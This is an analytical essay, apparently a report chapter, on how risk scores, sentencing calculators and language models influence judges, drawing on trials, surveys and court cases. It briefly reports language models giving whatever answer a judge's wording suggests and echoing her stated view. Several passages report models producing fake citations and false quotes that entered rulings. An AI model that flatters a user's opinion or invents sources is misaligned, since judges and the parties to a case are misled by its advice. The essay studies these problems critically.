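Most studies of risk tools are less rigorous than the Wisconsin trial. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies in 2019 and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. At an odds ratio of 0.63, a court that had locked up 50 percent of defendants would now lock up about 39 percent. At 0.85, a reoffending rate of 30 percent would fall to about 27 percent.

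Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall from 50 to 39 percent would matter a great deal to the people affected. The quality of the studies is a more serious problem. More than half had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. For example, a county that adopts a risk tool to empty its jail may also relax its bail rules, and a researcher comparing the years before and after would attribute the effects of both changes to the tool.

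Lawyers do not always hear this warning. According to an American Bar Association article (ABA, 2026), tools that assess criminal history "have been shown to decrease reliance on pretrial detention" and to reduce missed court dates and new crime. The Wisconsin trial found none of these benefits in its interim data.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a score, but they usually test members of the public instead of judges. In a 2019 experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, Green and Chen found that advice made people more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm. The advice also affected their predictions for Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high.

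In a 2020 experiment by Skeem and colleagues, judges considered hypothetical sentencing cases. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reports that risk information led the judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. A score can therefore make a judge harsher towards one group even when its average effect across all defendants looks modest.

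### Have these studies ruled out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They point out that judges often override risk tools, that the Wisconsin trial found no effect on errors, and that Virginia's tool became less influential over time. They think this should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias, but they call for longer studies.

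Judges overrode the advice often enough to show that they were not simply obeying it. But the review gives 70 percent as the agreement rate for judges who saw the PSA, when that is the rate for cases in which they did not see it. When they saw it, the rate was 75.5 percent, and the difference is the evidence that the PSA influenced them. A judge who overrides the advice can also still be relying on it, if the judge moved only part of the way towards it.

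The PSA could have made some decisions worse even though the overall error rate barely changed. If the PSA only ever moved judges towards its recommendations, it changed about 53 of the 948 decisions made with it. If 27 of those changes were improvements and 26 were mistakes, the error rate would stay almost the same, but 26 people would have received a worse decision because of the PSA. Bail became more common where the PSA recommended it and less common elsewhere. These changes largely offset each other, so the overall bail rate stayed nearly constant.

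The trial makes widespread, blind deference to the PSA very unlikely, since the reliance level was probably below a third. It cannot show whether judges gave the PSA too much weight in the cases where they followed it. The Wisconsin and Virginia data don't record whether judges checked the facts behind a score, which is the behavior at issue in automation bias.

Averages may also hide selective adherence. A judge who follows lenient advice for white defendants but ignores it for Black defendants might have the same override rate as a judge who follows it at random. She may give the tool too much weight when the defendant is white and too little when the defendant is Black.

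The decline in Virginia is good evidence that judges did not become steadily more dependent on that tool. But they had little reason to defer to it, because they could ignore its recommendation without explanation as long as the sentence fell within the guideline range. A Chinese judge who departs from similar cases may have to justify the decision to her superiors, and that alone could increase her reliance on software over time.

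These findings may not apply to estimates that suggest a sentence in months. A judge given a risk category still has to work out the sentence, but she can copy a sentencing calculator's number or adjust her own sentence towards it. False risk scores can shift people's forecasts in the same way, but even then the judge has to decide, based on her views on punishment, what sentence the forecast justifies.

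Virginia's worksheets gave judges both a suggested sentence range and a risk category. About 80 percent of sentences complied with the guidelines, while judges followed only 44 percent of recommendations for an alternative punishment. The comparison is imperfect because a judge who departs from the guidelines must explain why in writing. The sex offence tool changed the range itself. People just above its first cutoff, where the top of the range rose by 50 percent, received sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it, compared with a difference of 23 percent at the cutoff for the nonviolent tick box. The offenders and sentences were very different, so this is weak evidence that numbers influence judges more than categories do. But it does not support assuming that a judge who often ignores a risk category would be as willing to depart from a suggested sentence.

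## Language models as advisers to judges

A sentencing calculator answers one kind of question, but a judge can ask a language model what the law on cocaine possession is, which facts count in the defendant's favour, how long his sentence should be and how to put the judgment into plainer English, all in one conversation. This makes it harder to separate estimates from ordinary office help. Using a model to edit the judgment's wording probably doesn't affect the length of the sentence, but a reply such as "two to four months would be appropriate" gives the judge a sentencing range.

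### A number that comes with reasons

According to Englich's account of anchoring, a judge who sees a figure of ten months looks for facts that would justify it. A language model does that search for her. It can write a good argument for ten months, citing the earlier theft, the missed court date and the need for deterrence, but it could argue equally well for a fine. The judge can check whether the defendant missed a court date, but not how many months that should add to the sentence.

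The model's answer also depends on how the judge words the question. "Is ten months too lenient?" and "Is ten months too harsh?" suggest different answers about the same case, and models often give the answer the wording suggests. If the judge mentions that she is inclined towards ten months and the model agrees, it may only be repeating her opinion. Advice deserves weight when its errors are independent of the judge's, so this kind of agreement deserves very little weight.

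A model can give different answers to an identically worded question because it normally picks each word partly at random. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* repeatedly gave five models from 2025 an invented discrimination case. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The models in the Haifa study varied less than retired judges did, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the model and the question. A judge who asks only once cannot tell how much the figure might have varied.

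A judge cannot always find out where a model's figure came from. Critics of the US Sentencing Commission's database could show that its default average left out probation, because the Commission says which cases it counts. A model's estimate of "two to four months" may rest on judgments, news stories and online arguments in its training text, and nobody can list which ones. Many legal tools now retrieve documents before they answer and link to them, which lets a judge check a statement about the law. But a few documents that match the wording of her question are not a fair sample of past sentences. If the model instead queries a sentencing database and shows the query, she can question the result like any other statistic.

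### What judges say they use models for

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so daily or weekly. The most popular tool was the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw (38.4 percent), followed by ChatGPT (28.6 percent).

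The survey also asked what the judges used AI for, and 110 answered.

| Use in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, emails and other documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure represents two people. If the respondents were typical of the 1,738 judges in the courts surveyed, about 30 federal judges would be using AI to make decisions, though the number could plausibly be between 4 and 110. The survey had no question about what "making decisions" involved.

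Judges may also have under-reported their use. Just over half said here that they did not use AI in their work, but 15 of these judges had just reported using one of the listed tools, including three who used one weekly. Another judge used no AI tools but received research from a spouse who did.

Wu interviewed Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, for *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a Washington Post report from spring 2026. Before a hearing, Rodriguez uploads the court filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline that would take a law clerk up to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to the lawyers or for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument.

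The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in March 2026 with Learned Hand, a start-up that makes an AI tool for judges. The year-long pilot covers only certain civil motions for now. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing the tool, asks it for the controlling authorities in California on a subject. The company told the Post that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its tool.

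### Research, drafting and deciding

Rodriguez, Jessner and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, use AI to help draft rulings. They told Wu that they decide each case themselves before asking for a draft. This order matters because a judge who has already decided can compare the model's draft with her own view.

Deciding a case before asking a model to write the reasons does not entirely remove the model's influence. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that they don't support the result, and changes her mind. A model can write fluent reasons for almost any result, so a judge who relies on one is less likely to discover the problem and may keep her first view when she should change it.

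Using a model for research can influence the decision earlier. Rodriguez described uploading all the evidence in an imaginary age discrimination case and asking the model to identify statements that appear discriminatory. If it misses one and he doesn't read the full transcript, he has made an error of omission before he starts to decide. Patterson uses a tool to analyse the law based on the parties' filings and assess whether the law supports an argument, which on some motions is the question the judge has to rule on.

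When a ruling depends on the answer to a legal question, asking a language model that question amounts to asking it for the outcome. If a judge asks the model to correct her grammar, it does not affect her decision. If she asks it to find cases on late disclosure, it affects what she reads. If she asks whether a claim is legally sound, the answer may settle the case, but she could still truthfully say in a survey that she used AI for legal research.

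### The JudgeGPT trial

A trial in Pakistan avoided this difficulty by collecting large-scale records of what judges typed. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It draws on about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. For each question, it uses the keyword ranking method BM25 to find the ten best-matching passages and adds them to the judge's text before the model answers. Footnotes link to the passages.

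The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of all those in the country, to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course on using it, with six 90-minute lectures and practice in research, drafting and checking sources.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 judges got the general course without JudgeGPT.

Training in JudgeGPT greatly increased its use. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those who had taken the general course. Across both groups, the number of account holders logging in later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. Some judges may have moved to newer public chatbots. The third group, which did not have JudgeGPT, was never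 free of AI, since more than half of its judges already said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week.

The main result is that districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. A district that went from no trained judges to all trained judges would resolve an estimated 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district, about 20 percent of judges were trained, which gives 0.2 × 9,239 = 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3 percent of the average district's yearly total of 29,201.

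This figure compares districts that had many judges in the first class of trainees with districts that had few. It does not compare the three groups, because it uses court records up to 2024 and the two smaller groups started their courses in February 2025. The researchers found no significant differences between these districts beforehand, but they had randomised judges, not districts. The number of cases resolved nationally also rose by half between 2023 and 2024, so the result depends on assuming that the number would otherwise have risen in the same way in every district.

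The size of the effect is hard to believe. An average district has about 20 judges, so about four trained judges would have to account for the 1,848 extra cases, or roughly 38 more per judge per month. Yet active users had only 10 to 24 conversations each with JudgeGPT in a typical month of 2024, so each conversation would have had to lead to about two to four extra resolved cases.

A fault in the data may explain this. The paper's summary table gives a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, although a share can't exceed 1, and a few such values could distort the estimate. When the analysis uses the number of trained judges instead of the share, it also shows more resolved cases, but with much less certainty. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts work faster, but the 6.3 percent estimate is a weak basis for planning.

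The appeal rate barely changed, falling by less than 1 percent relative to the average of 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. These are appeals within the district courts, and it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

The researchers measured writing quality by having a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion better 59 percent of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and 42 percent of the time for judges without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated a sample agreed with the model 71 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent of the time, so the model's ratings are about as reliable as a lawyer's. Still, a GPT model may rate prose more highly when another GPT model helped to write it, and judges submitted the opinions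 themselves as part of the course. Length, readability, the number of legal references and bias in the language about women or Islam showed no significant change.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT

The researchers classified the conversations of 805 judges. The table shows the average share of a judge's conversations for the main tasks.

| What the judge asked for | Average share |
|---|---|
| An answer to a general question about the law | 40% |
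| Improvements to text the judge had written | 17% |
| New text, such as a draft order | 15% |
| Statutes or past cases | 12% |
| The right decision in a particular case | 8% |
| A summary of a document, or answers about it | 4% |

Compared with judges who took the general course, those who took the JudgeGPT course used JudgeGPT more for editing and summaries and less for open legal questions. The course had warned them that a model is especially likely to invent an answer when a question isn't tied to a particular statute or case. Editing is also easier to check, because the judge knows what she meant to write.

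Some judges nevertheless asked the model what the outcome should be. One described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. In a separate classification, Mehmood and colleagues found that in 18 percent of conversations, an average judge handed over a substantial part of the work, such as the decision, the reasoning or the whole opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts.

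At least half of the 805 Pakistani judges had one or more conversations that the researchers classed as asking for a decision. In the American survey, fewer than 7 percent of judges said they used AI to inform or make decisions. The two groups work under very different conditions, some of the Pakistani conversations may have been for course assignments that required AI, and a few may have been misclassified. Even so, the gap is a good reason to prefer conversation logs to surveys.

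The trial did not measure whether judges' conclusions moved towards the tool's. The researchers classified the prompts without JudgeGPT's replies, so they did not compare the tool's recommendations with the judges' subsequent decisions. Neither the appeal rate nor the improvement in writing quality can show whether judges' conclusions shifted. If JudgeGPT made judges slightly more willing to refuse bail, defendants might appeal no more often than before, and a better-written judgment can still reach a worse result.

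Researchers could use the randomness in a model's answers to test whether judges rely on them. They could put each judge's bail question to the same model a hundred times and keep the cases where its answers split evenly between granting and refusing. In those cases, chance determined which answer the judge saw. Suppose there are 200 of them, and judges granted bail in 70 of the 100 cases where they saw "grant" and in 50 of the 100 where they saw "refuse". The model's answer would then have changed the result in about 20 percent of these cases. Unlike an agreement rate, this would measure reliance, though only in cases that are difficult for the model.

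### Do models share judges' biases?

If judges follow a model's conclusions, the model's biases matter. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested language models for two human biases. The virtuous-victim effect is a tendency to think better of a person's character because someone has harmed them. The halo effect is a tendency to let one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, affect unrelated judgments.

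In the test for the first effect, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated the student's moral character on a 9-point scale. Three other stories tested the halo effect, each by changing only one detail. In the first, the models set an award for discrimination by a company whose prestige varied. In the second, they set a prison term for a person who stole from patients and was either a doctor or a receptionist. In the third, an expert from either Yale or Ohio State testified that a defendant was fit to stand trial, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10.

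| Model | Higher rating for the victim | Award against prestigious company, compared with ordinary one | Doctor's sentence, compared with receptionist's | Higher death-sentence rating with the Ohio State expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 0.9 | 2.0 times | 2 months longer | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.4 | 1.6 times | 1 month shorter | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 times | 13 months longer | 0.4 |
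| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 times | No answer | No answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3.1 times | 3 months shorter | 0.1 |
| People in earlier studies | 0.5 | 3.0 times | 8 months longer | 1.5 |

The virtuous-victim effect was at least as strong in every model as in people. The halo effect was mostly weaker in the models, especially for the expert's university, but DeepSeek treated the doctor more harshly than people did. A court could therefore reduce one bias and strengthen another by choosing a different model.

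Some of the differences in the table may not be biases. A doctor who steals from patients may have abused a greater trust than a receptionist who does the same, and many judges would count that against the doctor. Employees of a prestigious company may have lost higher wages. The expert's university is a clearer test of bias, since it should matter little if the evidence is the same.

The paper also reports that models, unlike people, did not give a lower rating to a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy. This result is weak because only the two ChatGPT models answered both versions of the story, and they gave the victim the maximum score of 9 in each, which left no room for a higher rating.

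The test used one story for each comparison and about ten answers per model, and its figures for humans came from other studies with different stories. Newer models have since replaced all five models it tested. The results are best read as evidence that models can have such leanings and differ in them, not as a guide to which model is fairest today. The test also examined models on their own, so it can't show whether a judge would notice the leaning and correct for it.

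### Rulings with invented citations

In 2025 two federal judges had to withdraw or correct rulings that contained AI errors. Julien Xavier Neals was hearing a securities class action in New Jersey, and Henry Wingate was hearing a challenge in Mississippi to the state education board's policies on teaching. Wu reports that, between them, the rulings cited cases that did not exist, misdescribed what a plaintiff had alleged and attributed false quotes to plaintiffs. The lawyers in the cases found the mistakes, and the judges said that an intern and a law clerk had used AI.

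Checks that require little legal skill would have caught these errors. Anyone who looked up the invented cases would have found nothing, and anyone who compared the quotes with the complaint would have seen that they were false. But someone in each judge's chambers put the text into a ruling, and the judge issued it with the errors still in it. The model's fluency may have contributed, since a citation in perfect legal form looks as though somebody has already looked it up.

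Other judges have had similar experiences in private. One told Jaitley and colleagues that a law clerk had asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written, and that ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's version were fake. Another had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

Specialist legal tools invent less than general chatbots do. In a 2024 Stanford study, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the company behind Westlaw, made mistakes in 17 to 33 percent of queries, fewer than general chatbots. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then. Links to real cases make invented citations easy to spot, but a judge has to read a real case to notice that the tool has misdescribed it.

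The two rulings are much weaker evidence about numerical estimates, because their known faults are in citations, quotes and descriptions, not in a number that a model suggested. They also don't show that AI changed who won, since the judges might have reached the same results with accurate citations. Two cases are too few to show how often judges sign unchecked text.

Mistakes in numbers would probably be harder to catch than invented cases. The opposing lawyer can prove in minutes that a case does not exist. If a model suggests eight months for Harris and the judge imposes eight months, his lawyer has nothing to look up and may never learn that a model was involved. Courts therefore probably know far more about invented cases than about misplaced reliance on a suggested figure, even if such reliance is more common.

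### An AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, has gone further than these courts with what it calls an AI arbitrator, which proposes the outcome. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the system handles two-party construction disputes that began after 3 November 2025 and can be decided from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it.

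The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a four-step process. The parties submit their claims and evidence. They then confirm that the system has summarised their submissions accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

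The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* advertises that the system saves 35–45 percent in cost and 20–25 percent in time, which could decide whether arbitration is worth the trouble for a builder with a small claim. The association also argues that a person remains responsible throughout. Its president, Bridget McCormack, says the human arbitrator must find and correct any faults before issuing the award, and that the award is the human's, not the AI's.

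Having the parties check the summaries is a good idea because each side knows its own case well and has a strong reason to object to mistakes. This check would probably have caught the false quotes in the faulty federal rulings. The parties have also chosen the system, whereas a defendant like Harris has no say in what his judge consults.

The parties' check is less effective for the proposed award itself. Suppose a builder claims $100,000 for extra work, and the arbitrator would award $40,000 based on the file alone. The draft proposes $60,000, with careful reasons. If she gives the draft a weight of 0.5, she awards $50,000. She may feel that she used her own judgment because she revised the draft, but the draft has still cost the losing side $10,000. Her legal responsibility for the award does not show how much of it came from her own judgment.

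An arbitrator who reads all the documents before the draft will be less influenced by it, but she will also save less time. If she starts from the draft, she will work faster but have no initial judgment of her own to compare it with. The association could measure how the order affects awards by having arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before they see the draft, then comparing those awards with the ones they issue when they read the draft first.

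## What it means for a judge to decide independently

An arbitrator who signs a machine's draft is legally responsible for it, but many lawyers think that whoever has the power to decide must also do the deciding. On this view, a judge who takes Harris's sentence straight from a calculator fails in her duty even if the sentence is good. This objection differs from the charge of over-reliance, which depends on how accurate and relevant the estimate is.

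### The argument against deference

The argument has four premises:

1. The law gives the decision to a particular person.
2. That person must weigh the individual case.
3. The reasons she states must be the ones that moved her.
4. An estimate whose basis cannot be examined cannot supply such reasons.

If all four are true, a judge may not let such an estimate settle a sentence.

An old rule that someone with a legal power to decide may not delegate it without permission supports the first. The Quebec Superior Court (2026) applied this rule to an arbitrator, whom the parties choose for his expertise and character. It also cited the maxim "he who decides must hear". Defendants don't choose their judge, but many legal systems give them a right to a "natural judge", whom the law designated in advance. *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* (Losano, 2026) discusses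 AI-written judgments in connection with this right.

The Quebec court accepted, however, that decision-makers may use researchers, clerks and translators and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. The rule therefore forbids only handing over the decision. A judge who adopts every figure a calculator gives her has arguably handed it over, but one who reads the figure, thinks about the case and moves her own figure halfway towards it has not.

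The duty to weigh the individual case seems to count against any estimate built from other people's cases. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted the state's corrections department on the COMPAS violence score. The department warned that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

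But judges generalise too. A judge who expects a man with twelve arrests to be arrested again is drawing on what she knows about other people with long records, and her sample is smaller than the software's. When she weighs the individual case, she still has to use such knowledge, but she can also ask whether this person differs from the group in a way that the number doesn't reflect, as Harris does if he has entered treatment. The corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases for this sort of reason.

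Requiring genuine reasons has a practical basis. Quebec's Court of Appeal has observed that people who judge often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. A judge who gets her reasons from somewhere else misses this chance to catch a mistake.

People are often wrong about what influenced their decisions. Most of the German lawyers in the dice experiment called the prosecutor's demand irrelevant, although it had shifted their sentences. If a judgment were valid only when its stated reasons were its real causes, many judgments made without a computer would be invalid. A more realistic requirement is that the reasons must be able to change the result. The judge would have reconsidered if she had found, while writing, that her main reason for prison was false. A judge who asks a chatbot to defend a figure she has already adopted may not meet even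 this requirement.

People also sensibly rely on instruments they can't explain, which is a problem for the last premise. A judge in a drink-driving case needn't understand how a breathalyser works if tests have shown that it is accurate. A judge can likewise rely on an unexplained risk score if tests on similar defendants have shown that its forecasts are accurate. A suggested sentence can't be tested this way, since no later event shows whether it was right. The argument is therefore much stronger against an opaque sentencing calculator than against a well-tested risk score.

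### Guidelines, clerks and machines

Judges already rely on guidelines, precedents, probation reports and clerks. Anyone who objects to AI-generated estimates therefore has to identify something these aids have that the estimates lack.

| Aid | Can the parties examine its basis? | Who answers for it? | Can they contest it before judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing guideline | Yes | A public commission | Yes, including how it applies |
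| Earlier judgment | Yes, if published | The court that gave it | Yes |
| Probation report | Mostly | The probation officer | Yes |
| Law clerk's memo | No | The judge | No |
| PSA score | Yes, every point value | The court system that adopts it | Yes, if they receive it |
| COMPAS score | The answers, but not the weights | The company and the agency using it | In part |
| Chatbot's private answer | No | The judge | Only if she discloses it |

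Some of the machine entries in the table share features with the human ones. The PSA resembles a guideline more than it resembles COMPAS, because its rules are published. A chatbot's private answer resembles a clerk's memo, because the parties never see either.

A judge may anchor on "ten months" whether a clerk or a chatbot suggests it, so the clerk's number is not harmless. She still has good reasons to be more careful with the chatbot. She can ask her clerk why he suggested ten months, and stop trusting him if his reasons are poor. A chatbot will produce a plausible argument for almost any figure, so she learns less from its answer. A popular model can also push hundreds of judges in the same direction, while a clerk's mistakes stay in one judge's chambers.

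The parties' ability to respond to the estimate therefore matters most. If both sides can see a number and know how it was calculated, a lawyer can point out what it leaves out. Lawyers can't correct a number that is kept secret from them, whatever its source.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two of the five charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. The maximum sentence for the two remaining charges was 17 and a half years.

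The presentence report included COMPAS bar charts that rated Loomis a high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also stated that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. Judge Scott Horne then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the results of the risk tools, and Loomis's history, including his record on supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

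Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His lawyer argued in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) that any use of COMPAS at sentencing violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. Loomis objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account. A defence expert, David Thompson, added that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

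A case note in *36. Sentencing* reports that Loomis lost 7–0 and that the tool's developer had not designed it for sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his score, but not the formula. It accepted that taking sex into account made the forecasts more accurate, and found no proof that Horne had based the sentence on his sex. It also held that a judge can consider a score based on group data when sentencing an individual, if the judge weighs it with other information.

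The court allowed judges to consider a score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or set the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision would be safe. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

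Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and should give five warnings:

- The company has used its trade secret to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
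- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- Its developers made it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected the warnings to change as new research appeared. If someone tested COMPAS in Wisconsin, for instance, the report should give the result.

The limits are hard to apply together. For Loomis, the alternative to supervision in the community was prison, so a score that counted against supervision also counted in favour of prison. The court's answer is that the score may contribute to the decision but not determine it. In a close case, though, any contribution can decide the outcome. Suppose a judge chooses prison whenever the reasons for it add up to at least 10 points. She gives the crime 5 points, the offender's record 4 and the risk score 2, for a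 total of 11. The risk score has the least weight of the three, but without it the total would be 9 and the offender would get probation.

One concurring justice tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. If relying on a score means letting it change the decision, this rule makes the score useless to judges. The justice probably meant that the score must not determine the sentence by itself, which leaves unresolved whether it may tip the decision in a close case.

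### Could an appeal court detect a breach?

When Loomis challenged his sentence, Horne said that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that Horne had given the score little or no weight. That may well be true, since he had other strong reasons for prison. But his statement is weak evidence for it, because he was defending his own decision and describing how he would have thought in a hypothetical situation.

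Horne also said the score had "reinforced" his view of Loomis. The company says COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history. Loomis's report listed 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests on probation and at least five returns to custody on parole. Horne had already counted this history against Loomis, so he may have counted it twice by taking the score as confirmation. The court treated the reinforcement as a sign that the score had not mattered much.

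Courts catch few breaches of the duty to give independent reasons. Suppose the facts of a case could justify three to six years. A judge would have chosen four, but a high score leads her to choose five and a half. She then cites the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, which support five and a half years as well as four. The appeal court sees a lawful sentence with adequate reasons. To win, the offender must show by clear and convincing evidence that she relied on an improper factor, but the evidence is in her head. The Malaysian High Court faced the same difficulty in the Sukerdi case.

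An appeal court can catch a judge who admits that the score decided the case or who gives no other reason. A second concurring justice wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would give an appeal court more to examine, but a judge can describe a tool's faults accurately and still give it too much weight. The same justice complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS. The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how the tool worked, and the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

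A court's files can contain evidence of how a judge reached a decision that the written reasons leave out. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports a Colombian case in which the defence found a draft judgment in the court's electronic file before the closing arguments. The draft already assessed the evidence and imposed an 18-year sentence for sexual offences against a child, and it showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court ruled that the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial needed protection. The strongest evidence was the timing, because a draft written before the arguments would have been just as objectionable if the judge had typed every word himself.

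### When the judge has already decided

Timing also settled an earlier Colombian case, in which a mother asked a health insurer to waive charges and pay for transport for her autistic son's treatment. The appeal judge ruled for the boy in January 2023 and included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court asked whether a judge or a machine had made the decision.

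The Corte Constitucional de Colombia found that the judge had decided the boy's case independently. He first stated his conclusion, then set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts, and applied them to the case. He announced only afterwards that he would question ChatGPT and copy out the answers. The court therefore held that he had not violated due process, and it largely upheld the result. It approved of his keeping the family's personal data out of his questions, but found that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. It also set out twelve principles for judges who use AI, including human control and verification.

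Whether the judge decided before consulting the chatbot is a sensible test, because a chatbot can't have made a decision that the judge had already reached. But the court inferred the order of his thinking from the order of his paragraphs, and a judge can consult a chatbot before deciding, then mention it last in the judgment or not at all. Anyone could review what this judge had done because he was unusually open about it. Applying a similar rule to a secretive judge would require evidence from outside the judgment.

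### Two rulings about unchecked text

Courts in Quebec and Argentina reached opposite results when a decision contained obvious traces of AI. The Quebec case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), began when a care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for almost two years in which it had places available but no residents. The agreement gave it 90 days to file a written complaint, but it waited nearly three years. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

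The arbitrator supported his own reasoning by citing an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The health authority argued that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. Justice Martin Sheehan replied that the claimants only had to show that AI use was more likely than not, and that the invented sources were enough to do so. He annulled the award in April 2026, concluding that the arbitrator had delegated his authority. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have previously annulled an award written with AI.

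Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had agreed to a decision by this arbitrator, who might have reconsidered if he had looked up the cases. He did not find that the result was wrong. The law did not let him annul an award for a legal error, and he rejected the claimants' argument that the result was contrary to public policy. He added that an award with minor AI use or a few false references could survive.

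Invented sources are strong evidence that the arbitrator didn't check the text, but weaker evidence that a machine chose the result. He may have decided that the claim was too late and then asked for a draft. Sheehan's reasoning covers that possibility, because he regarded writing the reasons as part of making the decision.

The Argentine case concerned a man sentenced to two and a half years in prison for robbery in Esquel, Chubut province. His lawyer had challenged the two most important pieces of evidence, security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images with the defendant and his car. The judgment included a sentence in Spanish, just before the part rejecting these challenges, that means "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Giammalva (2026) writes that the judge had forgotten to delete it.

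In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges annulled a conviction and ordered a new trial after they noticed a stray sentence that revealed the judge had used AI. Neither side had complained about it. The appeal judges objected that nobody knew what he had asked the chatbot, so neither they nor the parties could trace his reasoning. They also found that he had failed to supervise the output and had probably exposed the names of people in the case. Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, admitted that they would never have discovered his use of AI without the stray sentence.

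Prosecutors appealed, and in March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal examines the reasons a judge gives, not how he produced them. Deliberation is secret, and a judge need not account for the materials he used. Breaking the province's mandatory AI rules does not by itself invalidate a judgment, because annulment requires serious harm to constitutional guarantees or concrete damage to a party. The court sent the case to a new appeal panel to consider the defence's original objections, so its ruling did not confirm the conviction.

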